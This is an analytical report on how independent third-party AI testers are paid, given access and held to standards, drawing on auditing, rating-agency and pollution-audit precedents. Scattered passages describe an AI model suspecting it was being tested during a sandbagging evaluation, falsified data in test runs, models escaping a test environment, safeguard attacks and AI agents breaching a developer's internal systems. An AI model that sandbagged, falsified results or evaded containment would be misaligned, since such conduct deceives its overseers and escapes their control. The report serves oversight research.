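Financial auditing rules limit how much of a firm's fee income can come from one client. Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's *Ethical Standard*, a firm may not audit a listed company if it expects to get more than 10% of its fee income from that company regularly. For unlisted clients, the limit is 15%. The international code of ethics for accountants sets a 15% threshold for listed companies, banks and similar clients. A firm that exceeds this threshold for two years running must tell the client's board and arrange an outside review of the audit. After five years, it normally has to resign.

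A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to stay under the 15% limit. With six, each client supplies 16.7% of the firm's income, and with seven, each supplies 14.3%. Staying under the 10% limit takes eleven clients, at 9.1% each, because ten would put each one exactly at 10%. The firm needs more clients if their payments are unequal. If one pays twice as much as each of the others, it takes thirteen clients in total to keep the large one under 15%.

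A testing firm that specializes in frontier AI would struggle to find that many customers. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and Irregular named four large developers as customers in 2026. If those four supplied all of Irregular's income equally, each would account for 25%. Irregular would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere to bring each developer's share below 15%, and more than 60% to bring it below 10%.

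This standard may be too strict for a young firm. For smaller, private audit clients, the international code sets a threshold of 30% over five years, and a firm with four equal clients would stay under it. But frontier developers resemble the banks and listed companies that the strict limits are meant for, because many people who didn't hire the auditor depend on its verdict.

The limit also misses a good deal of dependence on clients. Arthur Andersen collected about $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, and would have met the limit easily. But the partners and the Houston office whose careers rested on that account did depend on Enron. A limit on fees also wouldn't count METR's free tokens, and METR's About page gives no dollar value for them.

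When a tester also sells to ordinary businesses, each developer accounts for a smaller share of its income. But an investor in Gray Swan explained that mentions in developers' system cards help it win that business, so developers influence more of Gray Swan's revenue than they pay themselves. It would be somewhat reassuring to learn that no client exceeded 15% of a tester's income, mainly because the tester could afford to lose any one of them.

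### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the inspected company pays comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit, in which an outside auditor measures the plant's emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each factory chose its auditor and paid for the audit. In much of AI testing, the developer likewise pays.

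Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the regulator to let them change the system for some of the factories. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to new rules and left the others under the old ones.

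The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants under the new rules, so no factory could choose a friendly one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory. Soon after the auditor's visit, a separate technical team repeated the measurements at a random selection of the plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

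Audits under the old rules were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%, so they caught at most about one violator in eight. Their readings clustered just below the limit, but actual emissions did not. Across all the pollutants, they wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

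Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which would cut that 29% to about 6%. Many of them worked under both systems in the same months. They reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules but kept skewing their results at the plants that paid them directly. Since they had the same equipment and training in both cases, incompetence can't have been the main cause of the false passes under the old system.

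Pollution then fell at the plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, according to measurements taken separately from the audits. A standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions are spread, so this is a modest shift across the group. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Presumably these plants had found it cheaper to pay for a lenient auditor than to install filters, until lenient auditors were no longer available.

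Because the experiment tested the reforms as a package, it can't show how much of the gain would have come from central payment alone. Back-checks may account for much of the gain, since an auditor who knows that another team might repeat the reading has a reason to report it honestly, whoever pays.

### What rating agencies did when they changed customers

Gujarat's auditors were small, little-known firms. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, are more like the better-known AI testers because their business depends on their reputations. Until about 1970, the agencies earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

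*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came only in bonds on which S&P had a stronger motive to be generous, because it could expect larger fees or because the borrower was weaker.

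This doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before. But if S&P was only correcting that, its ratings of other bonds should have changed too. The result also suggests that income limits may not prevent bias. S&P had many issuers to choose from and could have risked offending most of them, yet the new payment arrangement still seems to have raised its ratings.

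### How much of this applies to AI testers?

A developer that chooses and pays its tester can offer or withhold repeat business, just as a factory in Gujarat or a company selling bonds can. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just under the legal limit. AI developers have similar thresholds, such as the "High" and "Critical" levels at which OpenAI applies stronger protections, so verdicts that place a model just below the next level are the ones to check for bias.

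The size of the effect is much less certain. Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit to a regulator that could punish them, so they had a strong reason to buy a false one. AI testing is still mostly voluntary. A developer that fears a bad result can limit the test or skip it, so it has less need for a biased tester. On the other hand, financial auditors can face liability for false assurance, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), while AI testers work under no comparable body of professional law.

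A factory always wants a low pollution reading, but an AI developer has reasons to want either a high or a low score on a test of its model's hacking ability. A high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a launch, but it also shows customers and investors that the model is powerful. The developer's interest is clearer in safeguard tests, where it wants testers to find that its protections work. Payment is therefore more likely to lead testers to overstate a model's safeguards than to understate its abilities, so a paid tester's favorable safeguard results deserve more skepticism than its findings of low ability.

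Back-checks do not transfer well to AI testing. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney within weeks and expect a similar number, but a second AI tester might need weeks of expert work and still get a different result because it used better prompts or a bigger budget. Still, using a tester's records to repeat a small random sample of its runs would take much less work than repeating the whole evaluation, and would at least catch misreported scores.

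Irregular and Apollo are probably more like S&P than like the Gujarat auditors. They have well-known names to protect and technically expert clients, so fabricating findings would be reckless. They are more likely to favor the developer in close judgements, especially when an important customer has a weak model. This is an inference from other industries, and no one has shown that either firm has done it.

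### Other ways to pay for testing

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. An independent non-profit would choose the testers and pay them from the fund. They estimate that top companies' capital spending is $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six companies paying within that range would raise between $57 million and $300 million a year, a large amount for a field in which raising $71 million, as METR did, is a big success.

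The strongest point in the fund's favour is that testers would no longer have a financial reason to please a particular client. They could still fear losing access, because each developer would decide what they could see. Participation would also be voluntary, so a company unhappy with its results could leave and stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should convene the members and provide the initial funding. The Forum belongs to the developers, so a sceptic would want to know who appoints the non-profit's board. A tester that got all its income from the fund would also depend on a single payer, which is tolerable only if that payer has no stake in the results.

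They would also rotate testers after a set period to prevent cosy relationships. Large accounting firms can take over from one another, but if only two organisations can test for a certain danger, rotation means replacing the better one with the worse. Rotation would make more sense once the field has grown.

A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy on the industry could pay for a substantial expansion of auditing, and that either an industry body or an independent one could run it. But it would need a law, and a national law applies only to companies within its jurisdiction. Developers would also lobby over the rate and who spends the money, and if they came to dominate the body running the levy, the original conflict of interest would return on a larger scale.

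Insurers seem like ideal customers for honest testing. An insurer that covers the damage from an AI accident loses money if a tester understates the risk, and overcharges its customers or loses them if the tester exaggerates. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural principals, meaning the right party for auditors to answer to.

Insurers have a reason to pay for testing only if they cover the risk, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Koivula and Tlaie add that a severe AI failure could cause losses around the world at once, whereas car accidents happen separately, so insurers can average out the losses. They think insurance would work only alongside laws that make developers clearly liable for the harm they cause. Even then, an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses beyond the most it can be made to pay, and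 the dangers that worry METR most would far exceed that limit.

Government assignment is the closest match to the Gujarat experiment. A public body would choose a qualified tester for each model and pay it from public money or a levy. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its own audits in 2015. The state had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors who could measure any of them, whereas AI testers specialise. If a lottery sent a hacking specialist to assess biological risks, the report would be independent but useless. An official would therefore have to choose from a short list, and developers or ministers could then put pressure on that official.

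The United States came close to assigning credit raters after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would choose which agency rated certain complex investments, but the final law only asked the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and did not set up the system. Critics objected, among other things, that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. Both objections would apply to AI testing. Brundage and colleagues review these alternatives and recommend more research, but endorse none of them.

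## What access do developers grant, and who controls the report?

Even a tester that takes no fees needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The developer decides which version the tester sees, for how long, and which documents it receives. The contract may restrict what the tester can publish.

### Four kinds of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by how far a tester can look inside the model. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the tester fine-tune the model by training it further on examples the tester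 chooses. White-box access lets the tester read and change all the model's internal calculations and redefine what further training rewards.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about the model, which Charnock and colleagues call "model information". This includes the training data, the developer's own test results, the safeguards and the settings in which the model will run. A tester can have a lot of this information but little access to the model itself, or the reverse.

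To see what each kind of access can reveal, suppose a new model has learned from its training data how to find flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. Later training taught it to refuse requests to find these flaws and also suppressed the skill, so it does badly even when it complies. A few hundred worked examples would bring the skill back.

A tester who has to wait for the public product will mostly see refusals, which are useful evidence about the product's safeguards but don't show whether the model is able to do what it refuses to do. Rate limits on ordinary customers may also leave the tester with too few answers for reliable statistics.

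Before release, the developer might supply a helpful-only version of the model or switch off the classifiers, so that the tester no longer meets refusals. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because the tester sees only text. If the model then attempts the task and fails, the tester can accurately report finding no serious ability, but readers could wrongly conclude that the model has none. The model's chain of thought might hint at a missed ability, for instance by mentioning a promising technique that the answer then applies badly. One clear success in black-box testing proves that a skill exists, but failures are much weaker evidence that it is absent, because nobody can try every prompt.

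A tester with grey-box access can train the model on the worked examples and see whether the skill returns. If it does, anyone able to fine-tune the model could recover the skill too. This matters most for models that anyone can download and for closed models whose developers offer fine-tuning as a service. For other models, it matters mainly if somebody steals the weights. Fine-tuning can still miss skills, because testers recover only those they thought to train for. A developer may also object that the training taught the model the skill instead of uncovering it, and this objection would be fair if the set of examples were large enough.

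White-box methods depend less on guessing the right examples. A tester can alter signals inside the model while it runs, or use probes, which are detectors trained to recognise internal patterns associated with, for example, lying. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods found dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. But a failed search does not prove that the model lacks the water-plant skill.

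Documents could have saved the tester much of this trouble. If the developer had disclosed that the training data included a lot of material on water-plant software, the tester would have known where to look on the first day. The developer's internal results might have shown that its own staff had already recovered the skill. But the tester can't confirm what the model does from documents alone, and has to trust that the developer has handed over everything relevant.

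Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough to test a minor update to an existing model. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a model with a step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result. This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether an update is minor, and at present the developer decides.

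### What testers received in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that developers often restricted outside testers to black-box access, and that the terms of access varied between tests. In the hypothetical case, most of these testers would have missed the skill.

The better arrangements give testers more than the public product. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints and selected results from its own tests. Testers working on hacking and biology ran the model with and without its protections. Anthropic also removes its public models' safeguards for some tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

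METR and Apollo have had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, and OpenAI describes a case in which it made a real difference. Apollo wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test. It gave the model a reason to, by letting it understand that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway, scoring 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test. A tester who saw only the answers would have found this reassuring. But Apollo also read the reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. In the comparison samples the figure was 0%. The good behaviour might therefore not carry over to situations in which the model suspects nothing. (Chain of thought can mislead as well, because a model may not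 write down everything that influences its answer.)

Developers have been less willing to share documents. METR once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is easy for a developer to provide and reveals almost no confidential information, but it gives the tester nothing to check. "Did not contradict" could mean anything from close agreement to a lack of comparable tests. The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment saw much more, and the teams that Apollo and Transluce are sending to work inside OpenAI should see even more if the pilots go as announced.

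### Three days or four weeks

Irregular's evaluations usually take about 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. They typically involve at least thousands of simulations, run on the model due for release and at least one other model for comparison. Irregular can work this fast because it has already written its challenges and computers do most of the rest. Three days may well be enough to find out whether a new model beats the last one on a fixed set of tasks.

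Other testers had similarly little time, about a week, to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, roughly seven to ten times Irregular's usual turnaround. The work at OpenAI's offices is longer still, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo.

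In a three-day test of GPT-6 Astra, Apollo found falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If the runs were independent, a tester who made only 100 of them would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and one who made 1,000 would have had an 18% chance. Apollo had time for all 10,000, so the main bottleneck in a short test is people's time to read the records, notice something odd and design a new test to follow it up, rather than time for automated runs.

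Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about tests of up to three weeks, in which evaluators usually can't design new methods, build tools suited to the model or repeat failed runs. Being unable to repeat failed runs is a serious limitation because a model that fails a task due to a broken tool gets the same score as one that lacks the ability. A tester without time to investigate will record a weakness that isn't there. More time can also help testers correct errors that overstate the model's ability, such as successes that came from a loophole.

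Longer tests require more supervision from developers' staff and may delay the release. A model can also change substantially in 20 business days, leaving the tester to report on a version that nobody will use. A reasonable compromise would be to give testers an early checkpoint for the slow work of building tests, then a few days to rerun them on the final version. Developers could also keep the tested version available to outsiders after a newer one replaces it, which Charnock and colleagues consider important for letting others repeat the work.

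### Why developers set limits

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has good reason to be careful about who handles it. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after proving they can protect it. It singles out training data and model weights for protection.

Giving testers access creates some risks that are less obvious than a stolen file. The next-word probabilities that make grey-box tests more accurate can also let a tester work out details of the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester with several clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Irregular, for example, works for at least four competing developers. A list of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals if it leaked. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to prepare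 a real attack. Testers can also make mistakes. After models reached the internet from one of Irregular's test environments, OpenAI argued that the security around models has to advance as they become more capable.

Most of these concerns have practical solutions. A developer can offer grey-box and even some white-box tools through an interface to its own servers, without the weights leaving those servers. It can give testers expiring accounts, log everything they open and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could see certain material on site under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. These precautions are familiar in banking and other industries where outsiders inspect confidential information.

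Newer technical methods, such as secure enclaves, may eventually help too. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where a tester's program could run on the developer's data without either side seeing the other's secrets. Current versions are awkward to use because all parties must be online at the same time, and privacy tools of this kind still work poorly for very large computations.

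The security argument is strongest for limits on copying and weakest for limits on time. A tester who wanted to steal something could do so in three days, and one in a supervised room is not much more dangerous in the fourth week than in the first. The need for secrecy also does not justify letting a developer suppress criticism that contains no secrets, so the exact wording of the contract matters.

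### Who picks the tests?

OpenAI says that outside laboratories use their own methods in independent evaluations. That is valuable, but testers can still have little say over which dangers they look for, because the developer decides which organisations to invite. The developer also decides whether to name them publicly. OpenAI named its o3 testers in the Future of Life Institute survey, but the form also let companies report outside testing without identifying the testers.

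Sometimes the developer also supplies part of the test. In UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards, the malicious requests came from OpenAI. OpenAI knows best what its filters are supposed to block, but a test built on the developer's list can't reveal a danger the developer forgot to include. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and be free to adjust the scope when an issue emerges partway through.

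### What OpenAI's contracts say

Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI published excerpts from its own contracts in November 2025. It describes the excerpts as illustrative, so particular testers may have better or worse terms.

The main publication clause rules out commercial use and requires OpenAI's written approval before a tester's text is published. Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer. As written, the clause would let OpenAI refuse a report because it was embarrassing, or delay approval until after the launch, when customers had already made their decisions.

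OpenAI has approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo's on the earlier model o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5, so testers can use their right to publish in practice. These approvals don't show how many reports OpenAI has rejected or how much it asked testers to change. The confidentiality terms would probably prevent a tester from disclosing that OpenAI had blocked its report.

Some test results also stay confidential after a model launches. The clause covers the output of unreleased models, which it defines to include "versions and snapshots" that the public never receives. When GPT-5 launched, its early checkpoints and any helpful-only version remained unreleased, so results from them stayed confidential unless OpenAI agreed otherwise. Yet these versions reveal the most about a model's underlying abilities.

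Another excerpt is less restrictive. Most information stops being confidential after two years, except trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on a publicly available version. The excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a different type of agreement. The two-year expiry is of limited help because developers replace their leading models several times in that period.

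The ban on commercial use could make for-profit testers more dependent on OpenAI than charities are. Irregular and Gray Swan win business partly by talking about the models they have tested. If OpenAI read the clause strictly, the two firms would need permission from their own customer to put their test results in a sales brochure.

The clause also refers to cases in which OpenAI "licenses back" to the tester the right to use the tester's own work, which implies that OpenAI owns the work under at least some contracts. It is unclear from the excerpts whether OpenAI may train its models on a tester's questions. If it did, the next model might score well because it had seen the answers, and the test would no longer measure its ability. One precaution is zero data retention, in which the developer does not store the tester's inputs or the model's replies. OpenAI provided this to GPT-5's testers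 "where needed".

A complete ban on developers using test material would go too far. When testers break through a safeguard, the developer needs the details of the attack to fix the safeguard, and may want to train the model to resist the attack. The developer has no comparable need for the private questions in a capability evaluation. A good contract would set separate rules for each and require testers to write new attacks for the next round.

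Even without using a contract, developers can influence when a testing firm publishes. Irregular withheld its account of the 2026 test-environment failures until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes", so the public heard the customers' version first. Coordinating with affected clients is normal in computer security, and waiting may well have been the right decision.

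Developers need some right of review, because testers make mistakes and may not recognise a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues think companies should get a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. One way to do this would be to set a fixed period for comments, after which the tester may publish everything except passages covered by a short list of agreed exceptions. Standard terms, such as those in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, could also spare small testers from negotiating this with a much larger company each time.

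### How a tester can vouch for redactions

Some findings are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The developer could, however, use redactions to hide unfavorable findings.

An outside tester can reduce this worry by reading both the full and redacted versions of the report. The developer gives the tester the full report under a non-disclosure agreement and marks each passage it wants to remove, with a reason. The tester then publishes a statement on whether the reasons are genuine and whether the missing passages would change a reader's view of the conclusion. Readers can still follow the argument if the developer removes the name of a virus from a biology test, but the tester should object if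 it removes the share of attacks that got past its filters, because readers can't follow the argument without that figure.

The tester can vouch only for the report it received, so its statement should also describe what the tester could not see. The developer may have left an awkward experiment out of the full version too. The tester also needs an unconditional right to publish the statement. Under OpenAI's publication clause, even a sentence such as "we disagree with two of the redactions" would seem to need OpenAI's approval. A contract could solve this by guaranteeing that the tester may publish its verdict on the redactions, as long as it doesn't disclose the redacted material.

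### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can open an account and test a model after its release. These testers choose what to study and don't need a developer's approval to publish, so they avoid most of the problems described above. But their access is poor, because they see the public product with its safeguards on, and only once it is already in use. An uninvited tester would have been unlikely to find the hidden skill in the water-plant example unless the developer had released the weights or offered fine-tuning.

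Independent researchers take risks that contractors don't. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose flaws. A ban is a serious penalty for someone whose next paper depends on the same model.

People who probe a company's systems may also break the law. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, however. The policy also fits AI research imperfectly, because persuading a chatbot to give dangerous advice is not obviously hacking.

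One proposed way to fill this gap is a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who follow certain rules will not face legal action. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, launched one for good-faith research on AI systems. It is meant to set a shared standard for what testing a company authorises. A voluntary framework protects researchers only at companies that adopt it, and a company has less reason to adopt it the more it has to hide. Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for auditors who follow established good practice.

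A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to apply such conditions. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had found ways into sensitive systems at Anthropic in less than 12 hours. The information within reach included salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which drew on reporting by *The Washington Post*. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws for a reward, subject to rules.

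Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customer contact details and basic account records, but said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done, and of exaggerating the findings' significance for national security. A Chinese account of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral said it had followed best practice for security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

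Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the *Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have done better. His review and Anthropic's own confirmation make the core finding fairly solid, regardless of what Cathedral disclosed.

Cathedral was not disinterested, even though it had no testing contract. It sells cybersecurity tools to the US government and businesses, so breaking into a famous AI developer is good publicity. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Its investors include Sequoia Capital, which led Irregular's 2025 funding round.

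HackerOne advises researchers covered by its general safe harbour for security work to ask before doing anything borderline, and says both sides should look to common best practices if they later disagree about whether the research was in good faith. Cathedral appealed to best practice, while Anthropic appealed to the rules of its programme, and both could be partly right. Someone independent of both companies would have to compare Cathedral's disclosures with Anthropic's logs to settle the dispute.

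## What rules define an independent and competent tester?

Most of the rules AI testers follow are voluntary, and testers wrote many of them. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) deals most directly with independence. It sets common terms for outside tests.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that had formed by the end of 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's public launch, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), but none from Irregular, Gray Swan or Apollo. The speaker list is only weak evidence of who belongs to the forum. But the organisations most visibly behind the standard are non-profits, which have fewer of the commercial conflicts that an independence rule has to address.

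### What AEF-1 asks for

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It has also published a statement of how it meets the standard, under five headings.

A tester needs enough access and resources to do the job. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports name the versions it received and state whether the access was too limited to judge some risk. Financial auditors work under a stricter rule, which may require them to qualify their opinion or refuse to give one if a company withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without good reason.

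**Conflicts of interest.** AEF-1 does not forbid fees, but no payment may depend on the findings, and the tester must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of a test, takes no money for other tests, and discloses which applies. It does not let any developer control its work, financially or otherwise.

**Autonomy** means that the tester chooses its own methods. According to Brundage and colleagues, this covers the measures, the ways of bringing out the behaviour being tested and the criteria for success or failure. The developer can't limit the tester to checking an approach the developer picked. SecureBio also keeps control of the analysis and writing of its public reports.

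To be **transparent**, testers should give readers enough detail to interpret the results. For SecureBio, that means naming the tests, tools and settings, giving the scores, and stating how long it had access to the model.

SecureBio shows developers its report before publication so they can point out confidential business information. It removes trade secrets and anything that could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

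The rule on secrets is hard to reconcile with the publication clause in OpenAI's sample contract, which lets OpenAI block a report's publication for any reason. A tester bound by that clause could promise to follow AEF-1 and then be prevented by its contract from doing so. SecureBio did publish its own report on GPT-5.5, so OpenAI either gave it better terms or approved the text.

All five headings concern the terms of the job, so a tester with poor questions and a weak understanding of virology could satisfy all of them.

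### What the standard lets through

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the sharpest public criticism of AEF-1, opens with a hypothetical example. A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up a testing organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that the company would not invite him back after a harsh report.

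Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 misses most of this. Its check on employment leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Testers must disclose any stake a competing developer holds in them, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors' own stakes in AI companies can stay undisclosed. The standard also can't deal with a developer's power to grant or refuse access for future tests.

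The gap on job offers looks like the most serious of these and the easiest to fix. The credit analysts who moved to companies they had rated were generous to those companies before they left, a period that a check on current employment would miss. One more line on the disclosure form would cover job offers. Donors' stakes are harder to address, because a charity may not know everything its donors own and the influence of those stakes is more remote than that of a salary.

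Rules that bind only testers cannot guarantee future access, because the developer controls it. A developer could promise several rounds of access in advance, or a law could require it. Some items on Bak-Coleman's list are therefore complaints about the limits of any voluntary code, and AEF-1's title refers only to minimum conditions. But a tester that cites AEF-1 as proof of its independence is claiming more than that it meets minimum conditions.

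Nobody was responsible for checking compliance with AEF-1 when Brundage and colleagues published their proposals in January 2026. They recommended that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent watchdogs, which would check, among other things, whether assessments meet the standard. Until someone checks this, readers can rely only on the tester's word and what the published report reveals.

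The Forum has since set stricter conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for this kind of access, it published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) repeats the ban on rewards tied to findings and asks for full editorial control. It adds that a testing organisation should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer.

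That condition would affect commercial testers most, because Irregular does model-training work, Gray Swan offers defence products and Apollo offers monitoring software. Any of the three might still meet it, depending on what each developer buys and how much counts as significant. Asking a firm whether it meets this condition is more precise than asking whether it is independent.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how to write such agreements, adds rotation as a safeguard against testers growing too familiar with their hosts. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment. Evaluators who work in the developer's office on its laptops therefore have reason to agree beforehand on who controls those materials.

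### Official guidance on competence

The closest thing to an official manual on tester competence is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 expressly for third-party evaluators. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the European Union.

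Under the guidance, evaluators should first write down why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. They should then survey existing tests and inspect individual questions where they can. They should check whether a test is saturated, meaning the best models all score too highly for it to separate them, and whether a model may have seen the answers in training. If a machine grades the answers, people should grade a representative sample too. When evaluators adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

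An evaluator who kept those records would be much easier to check than one who published only a final percentage. Comparisons between models also become fairer. The network wants the same grading for every model but accepts that different models may need different prompts to perform their best.

The guidance's scope limits its use for judging security testers. It covers automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, which are Gray Swan's main business, and tests of what a model tends to do, which are Apollo's. It also leaves out tests of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, which make up much of Irregular's work. The network thinks many of the guidance's practices would apply to those tests, and it points readers to other protocols, including METR's. The guidance also doesn't cover building new tests or interpreting the results.

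That is a defensible place to start, because new evaluators will probably begin with ready-made automated tests. But a firm could follow the whole document and still not know how to run the kind of test that most affects a frontier model's release.

Shorter companion papers give non-binding guidance on some of the choices evaluators face. According to UK AISI, the French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators short of time or money start with what matters to the decision at hand. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default, so that readers can see a test's limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. It allows exceptions for material such as hacking datasets and details of successful jailbreaks.

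### How much confidence can an audit give?

A tester with three days and a chat window can't support the same conclusion as an equally careful tester who spends a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show that difference. Each level sets out what the auditor examines, for how long, and which kinds of error or deception the audit could still miss.

| Level | Time and material | Can detect | Can miss | Who audits | Rough cost |
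|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with specialists as subcontractors | $1 million or more |
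| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and relevant decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million a year |

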